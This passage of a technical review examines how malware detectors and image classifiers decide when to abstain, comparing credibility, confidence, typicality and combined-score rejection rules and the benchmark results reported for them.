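Adding a confidence threshold helped the single-set version considerably but hardly changed the other two. It also raised the number of thresholds to tune from two to four. Barbero and colleagues conclude that credibility is enough in general, and suggest that confidence makes up for some of the information lost by calibrating on a small set. But when the score is distance from one boundary, that distance determines both credibility and confidence. The second threshold can only change which distances the system accepts, so the gain from 0.762 to 0.887 may simply reflect a better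 cut-off. The experiment does not show how much a second test would add if it measured something different.

The poor results for class probabilities also call for cautious interpretation. A probability that rises with distance from the boundary ranks the apps within each class in the same order as credibility does. With a single calibration set, the right probability thresholds could therefore reject the same apps as credibility thresholds do. Part of the difference in results comes from the classifiers, because F1 without rejection was 0.405 in the single-set probability test and 0.440 in the credibility test. Credibility also spreads the calibration apps evenly between 0 and 1, which may make good thresholds easier to find.

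The rejection rate started close to the 15% used in calibration and rose slowly each year. On average the system rejected about 26 apps a day, compared with 20 at a 15% rate, so its coverage was just over 80%.

The F1 scores of zero in the last row show only that the classifier caught none of the malware among the rejected apps. Barbero and colleagues read them as proof that it would have mislabelled every rejected app, but F1 doesn't count benign apps that the classifier correctly lets through. About a tenth of all apps were malicious, so even if the system had rejected every malicious app, roughly half of the rejected apps would have been benign, and the classifier may have labelled many of those correctly.

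### Thresholds age with the data

A threshold tuned on apps from 2014 balances rejections against errors for that year's apps. As apps change, either the rejection rate or the error rate has to rise. In the main test, the rejection rate rose. In another test, Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds that rejected the fewest calibration apps while keeping F1 at 0.8 or above. The rejection rate then stayed below 10% for all four years, but F1 on accepted apps fell.

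Barbero and colleagues prefer the first outcome. Engineers can take a rising rejection rate as a sign that the classifier needs retraining, and in the meantime the system acts on fewer of its mistakes. But the rate can rise until the system rejects every app, as eventually happened when the researchers required all ten classifiers in the vote to agree.

*CITADEL* (2025), which proposes a way to update malware detectors with few labels, describes malware drift as often abrupt and unpredictable. In a test on Windows programs from 2017, a surge of unfamiliar malware arrived in a single month, and Transcendent rejected more programs without making additional errors.

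An engineer can also reset the thresholds regularly to keep them current. But if the thresholds always adapt to recent scores, the rejection rate can stay level while the classifier gets worse, so engineers lose the warning that a rising rejection rate would give.

### Rejection on apps from 2021 to 2024

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) is the most thorough recent test. Cavallaro also worked on Transcend and Transcendent. The main dataset has 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, with about nine benign apps for each malicious one. The classifiers were trained on the 2021 apps, then updated with 400 new labels a month. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022.

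At the start of each month, the researchers set the rejection threshold so that it would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. This rule needs no labels and replaces Transcendent's own threshold search, so the experiment tests the credibility score and not the whole method. They ran the experiment with Drebin and with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The vote in this experiment has five classifiers.

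| Classifier and calibration | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Share of errors among the 400 least credible apps | Change in F1 per month, all apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, single set | 31.5% | 37.5% | 27.2% | -1.34 points |
| Drebin, vote | 32.2% | 38.2% | 27.2% | -1.33 points |
| DeepDrebin, single set | 37.7% | 44.2% | 25.3% | -1.23 points |
| DeepDrebin, vote | 38.4% | 45.4% | 26.7% | -1.33 points |

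Rejection still helps, but much less than in the earlier test. The 400 least credible apps contain about a quarter of each month's errors, while 400 chosen at random would contain 12%. All four versions lost more than a point of F1 a month despite the new labels.

Credibility became less informative over time. Herzog and colleagues measured how often a mislabelled app had lower credibility than a correctly labelled one, where chance would give 50%. The rate fell from 71% in the first six months to about 60% in the last six for DeepDrebin, and from 66% to 63% for Drebin.

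Selective risk, the error rate on the apps a classifier acts on, shows the benefit more directly. The typical method in the comparison mislabelled 8.1% of apps when it acted on all of them. When credibility from the DeepDrebin vote determined which apps to act on, the error rate was 5.1% at 50% coverage and 3.4% at 10%. These figures look low because most apps are benign, so even calling every app benign would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

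Results on older collections were better. On apps from 2020 and 2021, rejection raised F1 for Drebin with a single calibration set from 72% to 87%, although 400 apps made up 37% of an average month in that collection. On another collection, covering 2013 to 2018, F1 hardly declined. A company can't assume that results on one collection will hold for its own apps.

Herzog and colleagues also found that abstaining lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the 16 combinations of classifier and score that they tested. For example, suppose a classifier sees 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. It flags 60 and is right about 40 of them, so F1 is 50%. If it rejects 100 apps that it had called benign, including 20 malicious ones, F1 on the rest rises to 57%. If it instead rejects 30 of the apps it had flagged, half of them malicious, F1 can fall to 43%, even though a larger share of the rejected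 classifications were wrong. F1 here doesn't count malware that analysts later find in quarantine, so a fall in F1 doesn't necessarily mean that the whole system catches less.

### Malware that looks typical

The same comparison includes a real typicality test, CADE (2021), which measures how far an app lies from the centre of the nearest class and treats distant apps as suspect. Herzog and colleagues found that the classifier was wrong on 16.8% of the 1% of apps that CADE rated most typical, about twice the overall error rate. These apps should have been the safest to act on if atypical apps caused most errors. Selective risk stayed above the overall rate until coverage reached about 35%. When the researchers ranked the same predictions by the classifier's own probability, the error rate in the top 1% was 9.5%.

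Malware that closely resembles benign apps would produce this pattern, and attackers have good reason to write it that way. Drebin, for example, adds up a weight for each feature, so an attacker can add harmless components that are common in benign apps. Each one moves the app further onto the benign side of the boundary, which raises its credibility as "benign" and lowers its p-value for "malicious". With enough additions, the malware passes both thresholds.

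Some malware resembles benign apps even without being disguised. Barbero and colleagues give the example of access to a phone's contacts, which is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app. If a new kind of malware has the same recorded features as benign apps, no threshold calculated from those features can separate them.

Herzog and colleagues tested natural drift, with no attacker studying the rejection rule and designing malware to get past it. Their results therefore probably overstate how well a detector would perform against such an attacker.

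### Who labels the rejected apps?

Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. Their system's 26 rejections a day fit within that limit, but their dataset contains only about 140 apps a day. Herzog and colleagues report that the security company Kaspersky found 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025, or more than 2,200 a day. Rejecting 15% of those would leave about 335 a day to label, about four times the estimated capacity, before counting any benign apps. *CITADEL* calls sustained labelling impractical at Android's scale.

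Engineers can also use the labels to retrain the classifier. Choosing which new examples to label for this purpose is called active learning, and apps that the classifier can't judge are often useful choices. *DRMD* (2025), which trains a detector to classify and reject at the same time, points out that rejection and active learning are similar enough that a method designed for one can be used for the other.

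The benefit of using credibility depends on how many labels and rejections are allowed. When Herzog and colleagues allowed only 50 labels and about 50 rejections a month, credibility raised F1 on accepted apps by less than one point, compared with six or seven points at 400. F1 without rejection was also lower with the smaller budget, at 31% instead of 38% for the DeepDrebin vote.

One way to avoid labeling drifting apps by hand is to let the classifier label them itself. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, retrains on its own predictions. In a two-year test by Barbero and colleagues, its performance was mediocre but steady for about 20 months, then deteriorated because training on wrong labels had made the classifier produce more of them.

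Analysts' workload varies even with a fixed budget. In the main test by Herzog and colleagues, the budget of 400 apps a month came to 11.7% of arrivals on average. The four Transcendent versions rejected between 9.9% and 11.4%, and the shortfall grew over time. With CADE's classifier and its ordinary class probability as the score, the system rejected 23.6%, about twice the budget.

The work may also be harder than these experiments suggest. Herzog and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus programs on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and left out apps that only one had flagged, which are probably among the hardest for an analyst to judge. The experiments also assume that every label is correct and arrives immediately. In practice, antivirus programs can change their verdicts, so a classifier may retrain on a label that later turns out to be wrong.

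## Image classifiers and the best rule for combining two scores

The wing's envelope sets a separate limit for each test, so it accepts an input that narrowly passes both but rejects one that narrowly fails one test, even if it does very well on the other. Image recognition researchers have studied whether a system should combine the two scores before deciding.

### One problem with two kinds of mistake

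Xia and Bouganis (2022) defined the problem in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. A classifier receives a mix of familiar images, which come from the same source as its training data, and outside images, such as a photograph of a car sent to a network that recognizes pets. There is no penalty for accepting a correctly classified image, one penalty for accepting a misclassified familiar image, and another for accepting an outside image, for which no available label is right. The aim is to minimize the average penalty over the accepted images. Like the wing monitor's selective risk, that average depends on the share of inputs that come from outside. Designers seldom know this share, and it can change.

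Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, use a version that leaves the share out. The system must accept at least a set share of familiar inputs, written tpr_min, and within that limit it minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{selective risk}+\alpha\times\text{share of outside inputs accepted}.$$

Selective risk here counts errors only on familiar inputs, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight given to accepting outside ones. With α = 0.5, a system that mislabels 5% of the familiar images it accepts and accepts 20% of outside images scores 0.125, regardless of how many outside images it receives.

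### Why the best rule adds the scores

The best rule needs two numbers for each input. The first, r(x), is the expected error, which for ordinary classification is one minus the probability of the chosen class. The second, g(x), is the input's probability density under the outside source divided by its density under the familiar one. A g of 0.1 means that the familiar source is ten times likelier to produce the input. Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule accepts an input when

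$$r(x)+\frac{\alpha\,\text{tpr}_{\min}}{1-\alpha}\,g(x)<\lambda ,$$

where the cut-off λ is set so that the system accepts the required share of familiar inputs. They also proved that abstaining doesn't change which label to choose. The most probable class is still the best answer whenever the system acts.

The proof treats acceptance as filling a quota with the least possible loss. Accepting each kind of input adds its density among familiar inputs to the quota, and adds loss from misclassified familiar inputs and accepted outside inputs. The best rule therefore accepts the inputs with the lowest loss per unit of quota first. Dividing the loss by the familiar density gives this ratio, which is a weighted sum of r and g.

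With α = 0.5 and tpr_min = 0.9, the weight on g is 0.9. The table compares two separate limits of 0.10 with a sum rule with a cut-off of 0.15.

| Input | r | g | Two limits | r + 0.9g | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.09 | accept | 0.171 | reject |
| B | 0.11 | 0 | reject | 0.110 | accept |

Suppose inputs like A and inputs like B each make up 1% of the familiar ones. A system that switches from accepting inputs like A to accepting inputs like B still accepts the same share of familiar inputs. Its selective risk rises by about 0.02 percentage points, but the share of outside inputs it accepts drops by 0.09 points, so the weighted total falls.

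The sum rule implies a limit on each score. Neither r nor g can be negative, so a cut-off of 0.15 rejects every input with r above 0.15 or g above about 0.17. The rule is stricter than separate limits at those values because it also rejects inputs that do fairly badly on both scores.

How much this matters depends on how many inputs do fairly badly on both scores. In the blue and red example, suppose outside readings are spread evenly between -20 and 20. With the same weight and 90% of familiar readings accepted, the sum rule acts from about -1.8 to 1.2 and from about 1.6 to 5.2. Separate limits of about 0.40 on r and 0.61 on g give almost the same envelope, because the ambiguous readings are in the middle and the unusual ones are at the ends, so hardly any are both.

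If all mistakes are equally bad and a share ε of inputs comes from outside, the right value of α, the weight on g, is ε/(1 − ε). The second term is then the odds that the input came from outside. A weight of 0.9 therefore suits a system in which about 47% of inputs come from outside. If only 1% do, the weight should be about 0.01, unless accepting an outside input is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

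### What familiar data cannot show

Calculating g requires knowing the outside source. Suppose that, in the blue and red example, outside readings come from a sensor stuck close to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The stuck sensor is about 36 times as likely as the two curves to produce a reading of 4, so the best rule rejects it. A reading of -10 is almost impossible from the curves but far less likely from the stuck sensor, so the best rule accepts it as red. If outside readings are instead spread evenly from -20 to 20, the best rule accepts 4 and rejects -10.

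The training data are the same in both situations, so no amount of them can show which rule to use. Franc and colleagues proved more generally that no method that learns from familiar examples alone can guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every familiar source and every outside source, however many examples it has. They built on a proof by Fang and colleagues for a version of the problem that assigns a fixed loss to each outcome. A method can still do well when the outside inputs fit its assumptions.

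A typicality test therefore always depends on an assumption about outside inputs, even if its designer never states it. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) identify one such assumption in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If outside inputs are spread evenly over the input space, g is a constant divided by the familiar density, so rejecting the inputs with the lowest density is the best way to detect outside ones.

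"Evenly" depends on the scale, however. An engineer could record the wing's signal energy as it is or as its logarithm. Switching to the natural logarithm multiplies the density at each reading by the reading, so the density at 10 grows tenfold while the density at 1 stays the same. A density limit can therefore accept a reading on one scale and reject it on the other. The ratio g doesn't change, because the switch multiplies both of its densities by the same factor.

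### Unfamiliar images with higher density

Density can also fail as a measure of familiarity in practice. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 images, which show animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. The house numbers received higher densities on average, at 2.389 bits per colour value compared with 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 images (fewer bits mean a higher density).

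Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap comes to about 3,300 bits per image. By that average, the model rated a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a picture of the kind it was trained on. The whole distribution of house numbers was shifted towards higher density, so the gap was not caused by a few extreme images. Two other kinds of model gave the same result, as did other pairs of collections, such as handwritten digits given to a model trained on pictures of clothing. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely.

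*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports that a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image has a higher density than a randomly chosen house-number image less than 10% of the time, so a density test would do worse than guessing. The paper also cites proofs that this problem can arise even with a perfect estimate of the density.

Part of the explanation is that the region of highest density may contain almost no data when an input consists of many numbers. Take 3,072 independent values, each from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every value is 0, but a random draw lies about 55 units from that point and practically never comes within 50. An input near the centre therefore has a very high density but does not resemble a real draw. Consistent with this explanation, Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a simplified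 model and traced the gap to the means and variances of the two image collections and the curvature of the model's density.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several remedies that researchers have tried. Some compare the density with a second model's, some correct it for the image's complexity, and others check whether it is typical for familiar images instead of merely high enough.

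Järve and colleagues instead estimated the density of the features that a trained classifier extracts from an image. They first used CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes, as the outside one. The familiar image in a random pair had the higher density about 87% of the time. The figure was 73% when the collections were swapped. Images from these two collections are harder to tell apart than animals and house numbers. Järve and colleagues conclude that density in feature space can compete with the leading detection methods, but don't argue that it is better.

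### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis found that methods designed to detect outside images often do badly at the combined task. They trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes and set each method's threshold so that it accepted 95% of the images the network classified correctly. The table shows how often each method also accepted misclassified images and outside images, with the figures for outside images averaged over nine collections.

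| Score | Misclassified familiar images accepted | Outside images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |

The detection methods Energy and ViM use the network's raw scores, and ViM also uses its internal features. Both accept fewer outside images than the top probability does, but they accept many more misclassified familiar images. Researchers usually judge such methods by how well they separate outside images from all familiar images. A method can improve on that measure by ranking misclassified images closer to correct ones, which makes the combined task harder.

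Xia and Bouganis's own method, SIRC, starts with a confidence score and corrects it only when a second score is unusually low. When the confidence score is the top probability p, SIRC's measure of doubt is

$$(1-p)\times\left(1+e^{-b\,(S-a)}\right).$$

S is the second score. One example is the negative of the "residual", which measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. A low S is therefore suspicious. SIRC sets a and b using only familiar data. The value a is three standard deviations below the average S, and b is one divided by that standard deviation.

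The second factor is 1.05 for an average image, so the doubt hardly changes. It rises to 2 for an image three standard deviations below the average, and to about 21 for an image six below. An image six below with a 99% probability would have a doubt of 0.21 instead of 0.01. But an image with a probability of exactly 100% has a doubt of zero, which multiplying can't raise, so it always passes, however strange its features are.

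SIRC limits the damage from a poor second score. On colonoscopy images, the residual did worse than guessing. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 45% of those images, compared with 14% for energy alone. SIRC accepted 18.1%, compared with 17.6% for entropy alone.

Xia and Bouganis rejected a plain sum because their second scores could not separate right answers from wrong ones, so giving them weight everywhere would make the confidence score worse. This doesn't contradict Franc and colleagues' theorem, which applies to the true r and g, because the residual is not a likelihood ratio. Franc and colleagues tested the sum with g estimated from real outside images. They used ImageNet as the familiar source and similar classes missing from ImageNet as the outside one, and accepted 90% of familiar images. The sum did best, with a weighted total of 13.9%, compared with 15.5% for SIRC,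 15.1% for g alone and 45.3% for confidence alone. They did not test a pair of separate limits, so these results do not show how much a designer loses by using such a pair.

### Plug-in estimators

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set a maximum share of all inputs, familiar and outside, that the system may reject. The best rule is again a weighted sum of r and g. They also showed that a threshold on r alone is best if only classification mistakes matter, and a threshold on g alone is best if only outside inputs matter. For the combined task, a confidence threshold alone can be arbitrarily bad.

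Their simplest method, which needs no outside data, puts existing scores into the formula in place of the true r and g. They compared methods by the average penalty for accepted images over all rejection rates, with an accepted outside image penalized three times as much as a misclassified familiar one. With ImageNet as the familiar source and the residual as the second score, their method beat SIRC on five of eight outside collections. On photographs of celebrities, for example, the average penalty was 0.145 for their method, 0.178 for SIRC and 0.241 for the top probability alone. On the other three collections, their method did worse than the top probability alone.

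The method did worse than the top probability on all eight when the second score was instead based on the size of the network's features. The formula requires a true likelihood ratio, and it can give far too much weight to a score on another scale. A rule that is optimal for the true quantities can therefore do worse than a single threshold when the estimates are poor.

*CORE* (2026) handles the difference in scale by subtracting each score's average on the training data and dividing by its standard deviation before adding the two. It says the sum flags an input if either score is unusually low, but a high score can offset a low one. An image three standard deviations above average on confidence and three below on familiarity totals zero, the same as an image that is average on both. The sum of r and g has less of this problem because r can't fall below zero.

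### Learning from deployment data

A working system constantly receives images without labels, some of which may come from outside. POSCOD, Franc and colleagues' method, uses them to estimate g. It trains a second classifier to tell the familiar training images from the unlabelled mixture, which gives an estimate of how much commoner each kind of image is in the mixture. If a share π of the mixture comes from outside, then

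$$\frac{\text{density in the mixture}}{\text{density in the familiar data}}=\pi\,g(x)+(1-\pi).$$

Rearranging this gives g. An image that the outside source never produces appears in the mixture at 1 − π times its familiar rate, the lowest multiple possible for any image. POSCOD estimates π from this lower limit, so users don't need to know π in advance.

The equation also shows why the method needs enough outside images. An error of 0.05 in the ratio changes g by 0.1 if half the mixture comes from outside, but by 0.5 if only a tenth does.

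The table shows Franc and colleagues' results with ImageNet as the familiar source and α = 0.5. Each figure is the weighted total averaged over all levels of acceptance, and lower is better. The third column shows the best result, chosen with hindsight, from any rule that used no outside data.

| Outside images | Top probability | Best rule without outside data | POSCOD, half of mixture outside | POSCOD, a tenth outside |
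|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes missing from ImageNet | 17.4% | 17.0% | 6.4% | 17.2% |
| NINCO, mostly animals and plants | 13.5% | 13.0% | 7.4% | 12.4% |
| Plants | 9.3% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Textures | 12.3% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Varied photographs | 11.1% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 9.1% |

POSCOD wins by a wide margin when half the mixture comes from outside, but loses on two of the five collections when a tenth does. Even these figures may be too favourable, because the results for the half-outside mixture match those Franc and colleagues got elsewhere by tuning the weight on the test images.

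POSCOD also had an advantage because its unlabelled mixture contained images from the same outside collection as the test, while the other rules used no outside images before testing. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the outside one, it still did worse than the top probability alone, with an average of 8.9% compared with 6.7%.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested how their method that learns from deployment data performs when the outside images change after training, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection. When the outside images in training and testing were both house numbers, the average loss was 0.221, although only a tenth of the unlabelled data came from outside. When the method trained on a large set of random photographs instead, the loss on house numbers rose to 0.289. Their simpler method, which uses no outside data, achieved 0.205. But on one collection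 of resized scenes, training on the random photographs reduced the loss from 0.321 to 0.187. Deployment data helps most when later outside inputs resemble earlier ones, which is a poor assumption for rare faults.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) compares how likely an input is among correct predictions with how likely it is among wrong ones, whatever caused the errors. This simplifies the problem by removing the need to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but it still requires knowing what future mistakes will look like.

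### The case for two separate limits

A designer can set separate limits on confidence and typicality without estimating g. Chow's rule gives the confidence limit, and the designer can base the typicality limit on how many familiar inputs they are willing to reject. To choose the weight in a sum of the two scores, the designer also has to decide how common outside inputs are and what they look like.

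Separate limits also reduce the harm a bad second score can do. If the typicality limit rejects 1% of familiar inputs, even a useless test lowers coverage of familiar inputs by at most one percentage point. When the scores are added together, a useless one can change the ranking of every input. Gogulapati combined confidence, entropy and distance using a statistical model trained on only 1,000 images, 76 of which were misclassified. Without distance, a misclassified test image ranked as more doubtful than a correctly classified one 92.4% of the time. Adding distance lowered this to 88.1%.

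Another advantage is that the system can give a reason for abstaining. Xia and Bouganis argue that a system doesn't need to distinguish outside images from misclassified familiar ones, because it should reject both. That is right if every rejected input is handled the same way. But a hospital might send an ambiguous biopsy to a second pathologist and recalibrate the system for images from an unfamiliar scanner. A system with a sum rule could record both r and g, but neither score alone would explain why it rejected input A in the first table.

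Two separate thresholds are also easier to audit than a sum. An engineer can check the confidence threshold against labelled familiar cases and the typicality limit against a collection of known faults. If a new kind of fault appears, the engineer can change the typicality test and leave the confidence threshold alone, but must recheck the selective risk of the inputs that pass both. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accepts any score, so it can also set a cut-off for the sum of the two scores. But with a sum, every change to the estimate of g alters the ranking of all inputs, and the engineer must recalibrate the whole rule.

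These advantages are worth having if the loss in performance is small. The theorem shows that two limits can never beat the sum when r and g are known exactly, but it doesn't give the size of the difference when they are estimated. Researchers have begun to measure how well two separate limits work, as in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026). A designer who finds many accepted inputs close to both limits could keep the two tests and add a third limit on the sum.

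## How much a second threshold helps on image benchmarks

*From Misclassifications to Outliers*, published in March 2026, measures how much an image classifier gains from having separate limits on typicality and confidence.

### Scoring the accepted images

The paper names four outcomes. A true accept is a familiar image that the system accepts and classifies correctly. A false accept is any other image it accepts, either a familiar one it misclassifies or an unfamiliar one. The paper gives no formula for true rejects, but they would be the unfamiliar and misclassified images that the system rejects. False rejects include every familiar image that isn't a true accept, even a misclassified one that the system was right to reject.

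From these outcomes the researchers calculate F1. In the malware studies, F1 rewarded catching malware, but here it rewards accepting correct answers:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{true accepts}}{\text{all images accepted}+\text{all familiar images}}.$$

Suppose a test has 100 familiar images, of which the network classifies 77 correctly, and 100 outside images. If the system accepts 65 of the correctly classified images, 5 misclassified ones and 20 outside images, F1 is 130/190, or 68%. A perfect system would accept only the 77 and score 87%, because the other 23 familiar images still count in the denominator. F1 also depends on the proportion of outside images. With 400 outside images and the same thresholds, the system would accept 80 of them and F1 would drop to 52%.

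DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring, is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test images. DS-AURC summarizes the whole risk-coverage curve by averaging the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each level of coverage. Coverage counts only familiar images. Accepted outside images count as errors.

### Similar and very different outside images

The confidence score in the main experiments is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the network assigns to any class. The researchers paired it with 18 other scores. One measures how far an image's features lie from those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. Another, ReAct, clips unusually strong signals inside the network before computing a score from its outputs. A third, Gram, checks whether features occur together in the same combinations as in training.

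One familiar collection was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The similar outside images came from two other collections of everyday photographs, and the very different ones were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The researchers also split the outside images for ImageNet into similar and very different ones. The table shows the best result among the 18 pairs.

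| Familiar images | Outside images | F1, confidence alone | F1, best pair | Average selective risk, confidence alone | Average selective risk, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 67.42 | 67.67 | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | very different | 57.03 | 59.16 | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | similar | 70.55 | 70.70 | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet | very different | 79.05 | 79.60 | 9.8% | 7.7% |

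The second threshold hardly changes F1 on similar images. On very different ones, it adds about two points for CIFAR-100, but a better single score would have given about half of that gain, since ReAct alone reaches 58.03. Average risk improves more than F1. It falls by about a fifth for ImageNet with very different images, which suggests that the second threshold helps most at settings other than those that give the best F1. A designer who wants few errors would probably choose stricter settings than those anyway.

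Gram has the lowest F1 when used alone, at 46.09 on very different images, yet it belongs to the best pair. A score that detects errors poorly by itself can still be a useful second test if it detects errors that the confidence score misses. The best pair also beat SIRC and an estimated version of the optimal weighted sum, though it was chosen from a larger set of second scores.

The lower F1 for very different images on CIFAR-100 is more likely due to the number of outside images in each test than to those images being harder to spot. Maximum softmax probability ranks a familiar image above an outside one in about 81% of pairs when the outside images are similar and 79% when they are very different.

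New classes that resemble the training classes are hard to detect because the network may never have learned the features that distinguish them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a distance-based score ranked a dog and a familiar image correctly in only 54% of pairs, barely better than guessing. They also trained a classifier on labelled features from ImageNet and from similar new classes. Even with the largest network they tried, this classifier ranked more than 5% of pairs wrongly, so no threshold on those features could do much better.

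Results on very different images may also overstate how well the typicality scores work. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) presents a hand-picked collection of new classes with as few changes of style as possible. Many detectors responded more to style than to new classes, and many reported improvements disappeared. A handwritten digit differs from a CIFAR-100 photograph in both style and class, so rejecting it doesn't show that a score would detect a new kind of animal.

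### What better training adds

The researchers also developed a training recipe, SURE+. It blends pairs of training images, mixes images with textures, favours network weights that still work well after small changes, and averages the weights over training. The table shows F1 with and without a second score. The ImageNet network here is newer and larger than the one in the previous table.

| Training and scores | CIFAR-100, similar | CIFAR-100, very different | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, very different |
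|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence alone | 67.42 | 57.03 | 75.42 | 84.38 |
| Ordinary, best pair | 67.67 | 59.16 | 76.82 | 85.33 |
| SURE+, confidence alone | 70.67 | 61.35 | 77.10 | 86.15 |
| SURE+, best pair | 70.76 | 64.76 | 78.01 | 87.13 |

On CIFAR-100, better training adds 3.25 points for similar images, 13 times as much as the second score adds. Part of this gain comes from better classification, since accuracy rises from 77.3% to 81.7%. The difference is smaller on ImageNet, where training adds 1.7 points for similar images and the second score adds 1.4. The second score also lowers average selective risk on ImageNet more, from 16.8% to 14.6%, while SURE+ with confidence alone lowers it to 15.6%. So the second threshold's small effect on similar images in the first table depends partly on which network the researchers used.

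Training that makes a classifier more accurate doesn't always help it handle images unlike its training data. SURE, the training recipe that SURE+ replaces, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 80.6% but lowered F1 on very different images from 57.03 to 53.09 when the system used confidence alone.

### Why DS-F1 and DS-AURC cannot show harm

The paper proves in a few lines that, on its metrics, the best pair of thresholds never scores worse than the best single threshold. Setting a threshold low enough to accept every image turns that test off, so the search over pairs includes each test used alone, and the maximum over a larger set of options can't be smaller. The proof would hold even if the second score were a random number.

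On similar images, for example, Gram alone has an F1 of 53.23, while Gram paired with confidence has 67.42, the same as confidence alone. The results match because Gram did little to improve the search's results. A designer who didn't know the right answers might have set a strict limit on Gram and rejected many good images, a risk that DS-F1 does not measure.

DS-AURC can also improve when the second score adds no information. When the researchers used maximum softmax probability for both scores, which amounts to using one threshold, DS-AURC still fell from 202.59 to 202.38 thousandths on similar images. This happens because the metric keeps only the best result within each narrow band of coverage. The drop is tiny, but some of the gains in the main results are also tiny.

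One of the paper's experiments contradicts the proof. An image has to pass both tests, so swapping the roles of the two scores should change nothing. But F1 on similar images is 67.46 with ViM as the typicality score and maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, and drops to 47.25 when the roles are reversed, far below what the softmax probability achieves alone. The program probably failed to search all the thresholds for the reversed roles.

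### Thresholds carried to another dataset

A test is fairer if the thresholds are fixed beforehand. The researchers chose them using CIFAR-100 and similar outside images from CIFAR-10, then applied them to CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. The second column below gives the resulting F1, and the third gives the F1 that the best thresholds for the digits would have achieved.

| Rule | Thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 | Best thresholds for digits |
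|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With the right thresholds, using two still works best, scoring 1.1 points higher than ReAct alone. But the pair carried over from CIFAR-10 scores 5.9 points lower than the right pair, which is worse than ReAct alone with the right threshold. The paper says that double scoring narrows the gap between choosing thresholds and using them. In this trial, the gap is wider with two thresholds (5.9 points) than with ReAct alone (5.4) or confidence alone (2.8).

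The carried-over thresholds were too strict. They required a class probability of 92.7%, while the best pair for the digits required only 37.1% and relied mostly on ReAct. Thresholds chosen on digits would be too lenient for similar images, because a 37% confidence threshold would let many of them through.

All the scores in this trial are low because the digits far outnumber the familiar images. A confidence threshold scores at most 27.2, even when set to accept everything, and at 77% accuracy that implies more than three digits for each familiar image. The trial covers only one kind of network and one change of dataset.

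Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied the same problem on a larger scale, with one threshold at a time. They combined three image collections, two networks and four scores, and tested each combination against nine threats: three sets of new classes, three alterations such as blur, and three deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the researchers chose them using examples of the threat being tested. Examples of the other eight threats didn't make up for lacking examples of that one. When the researchers had no examples of the tested threat, they did better using familiar images alone and choosing the threshold that best balanced the share of errors rejected against the share of correct answers accepted.

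Li and colleagues found a likely reason when they selected the features that best revealed one outside collection. Detection of that collection improved, but detection of others got worse. Similarly, adding a distance score to maximum softmax probability helped some networks detect textures, but gave no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on similar new classes.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

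A system needs protection from errors, but a typicality test detects unfamiliar inputs. A classifier may be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

In one example, a network classifies 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 80.4% when the images are brightened by a factor of two, and to 37.9% at a factor of four. Nobody can say how bright the images must be before they stop being familiar. If a monitor rejects every image brightened by a factor of two, about four in five of its rejections are mistakes, because the network would have classified those images correctly.

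Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every outside image and accepts every familiar one. In half of the 18 experiments with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. The missed errors were all on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the outside images were altered photographs or attacks.

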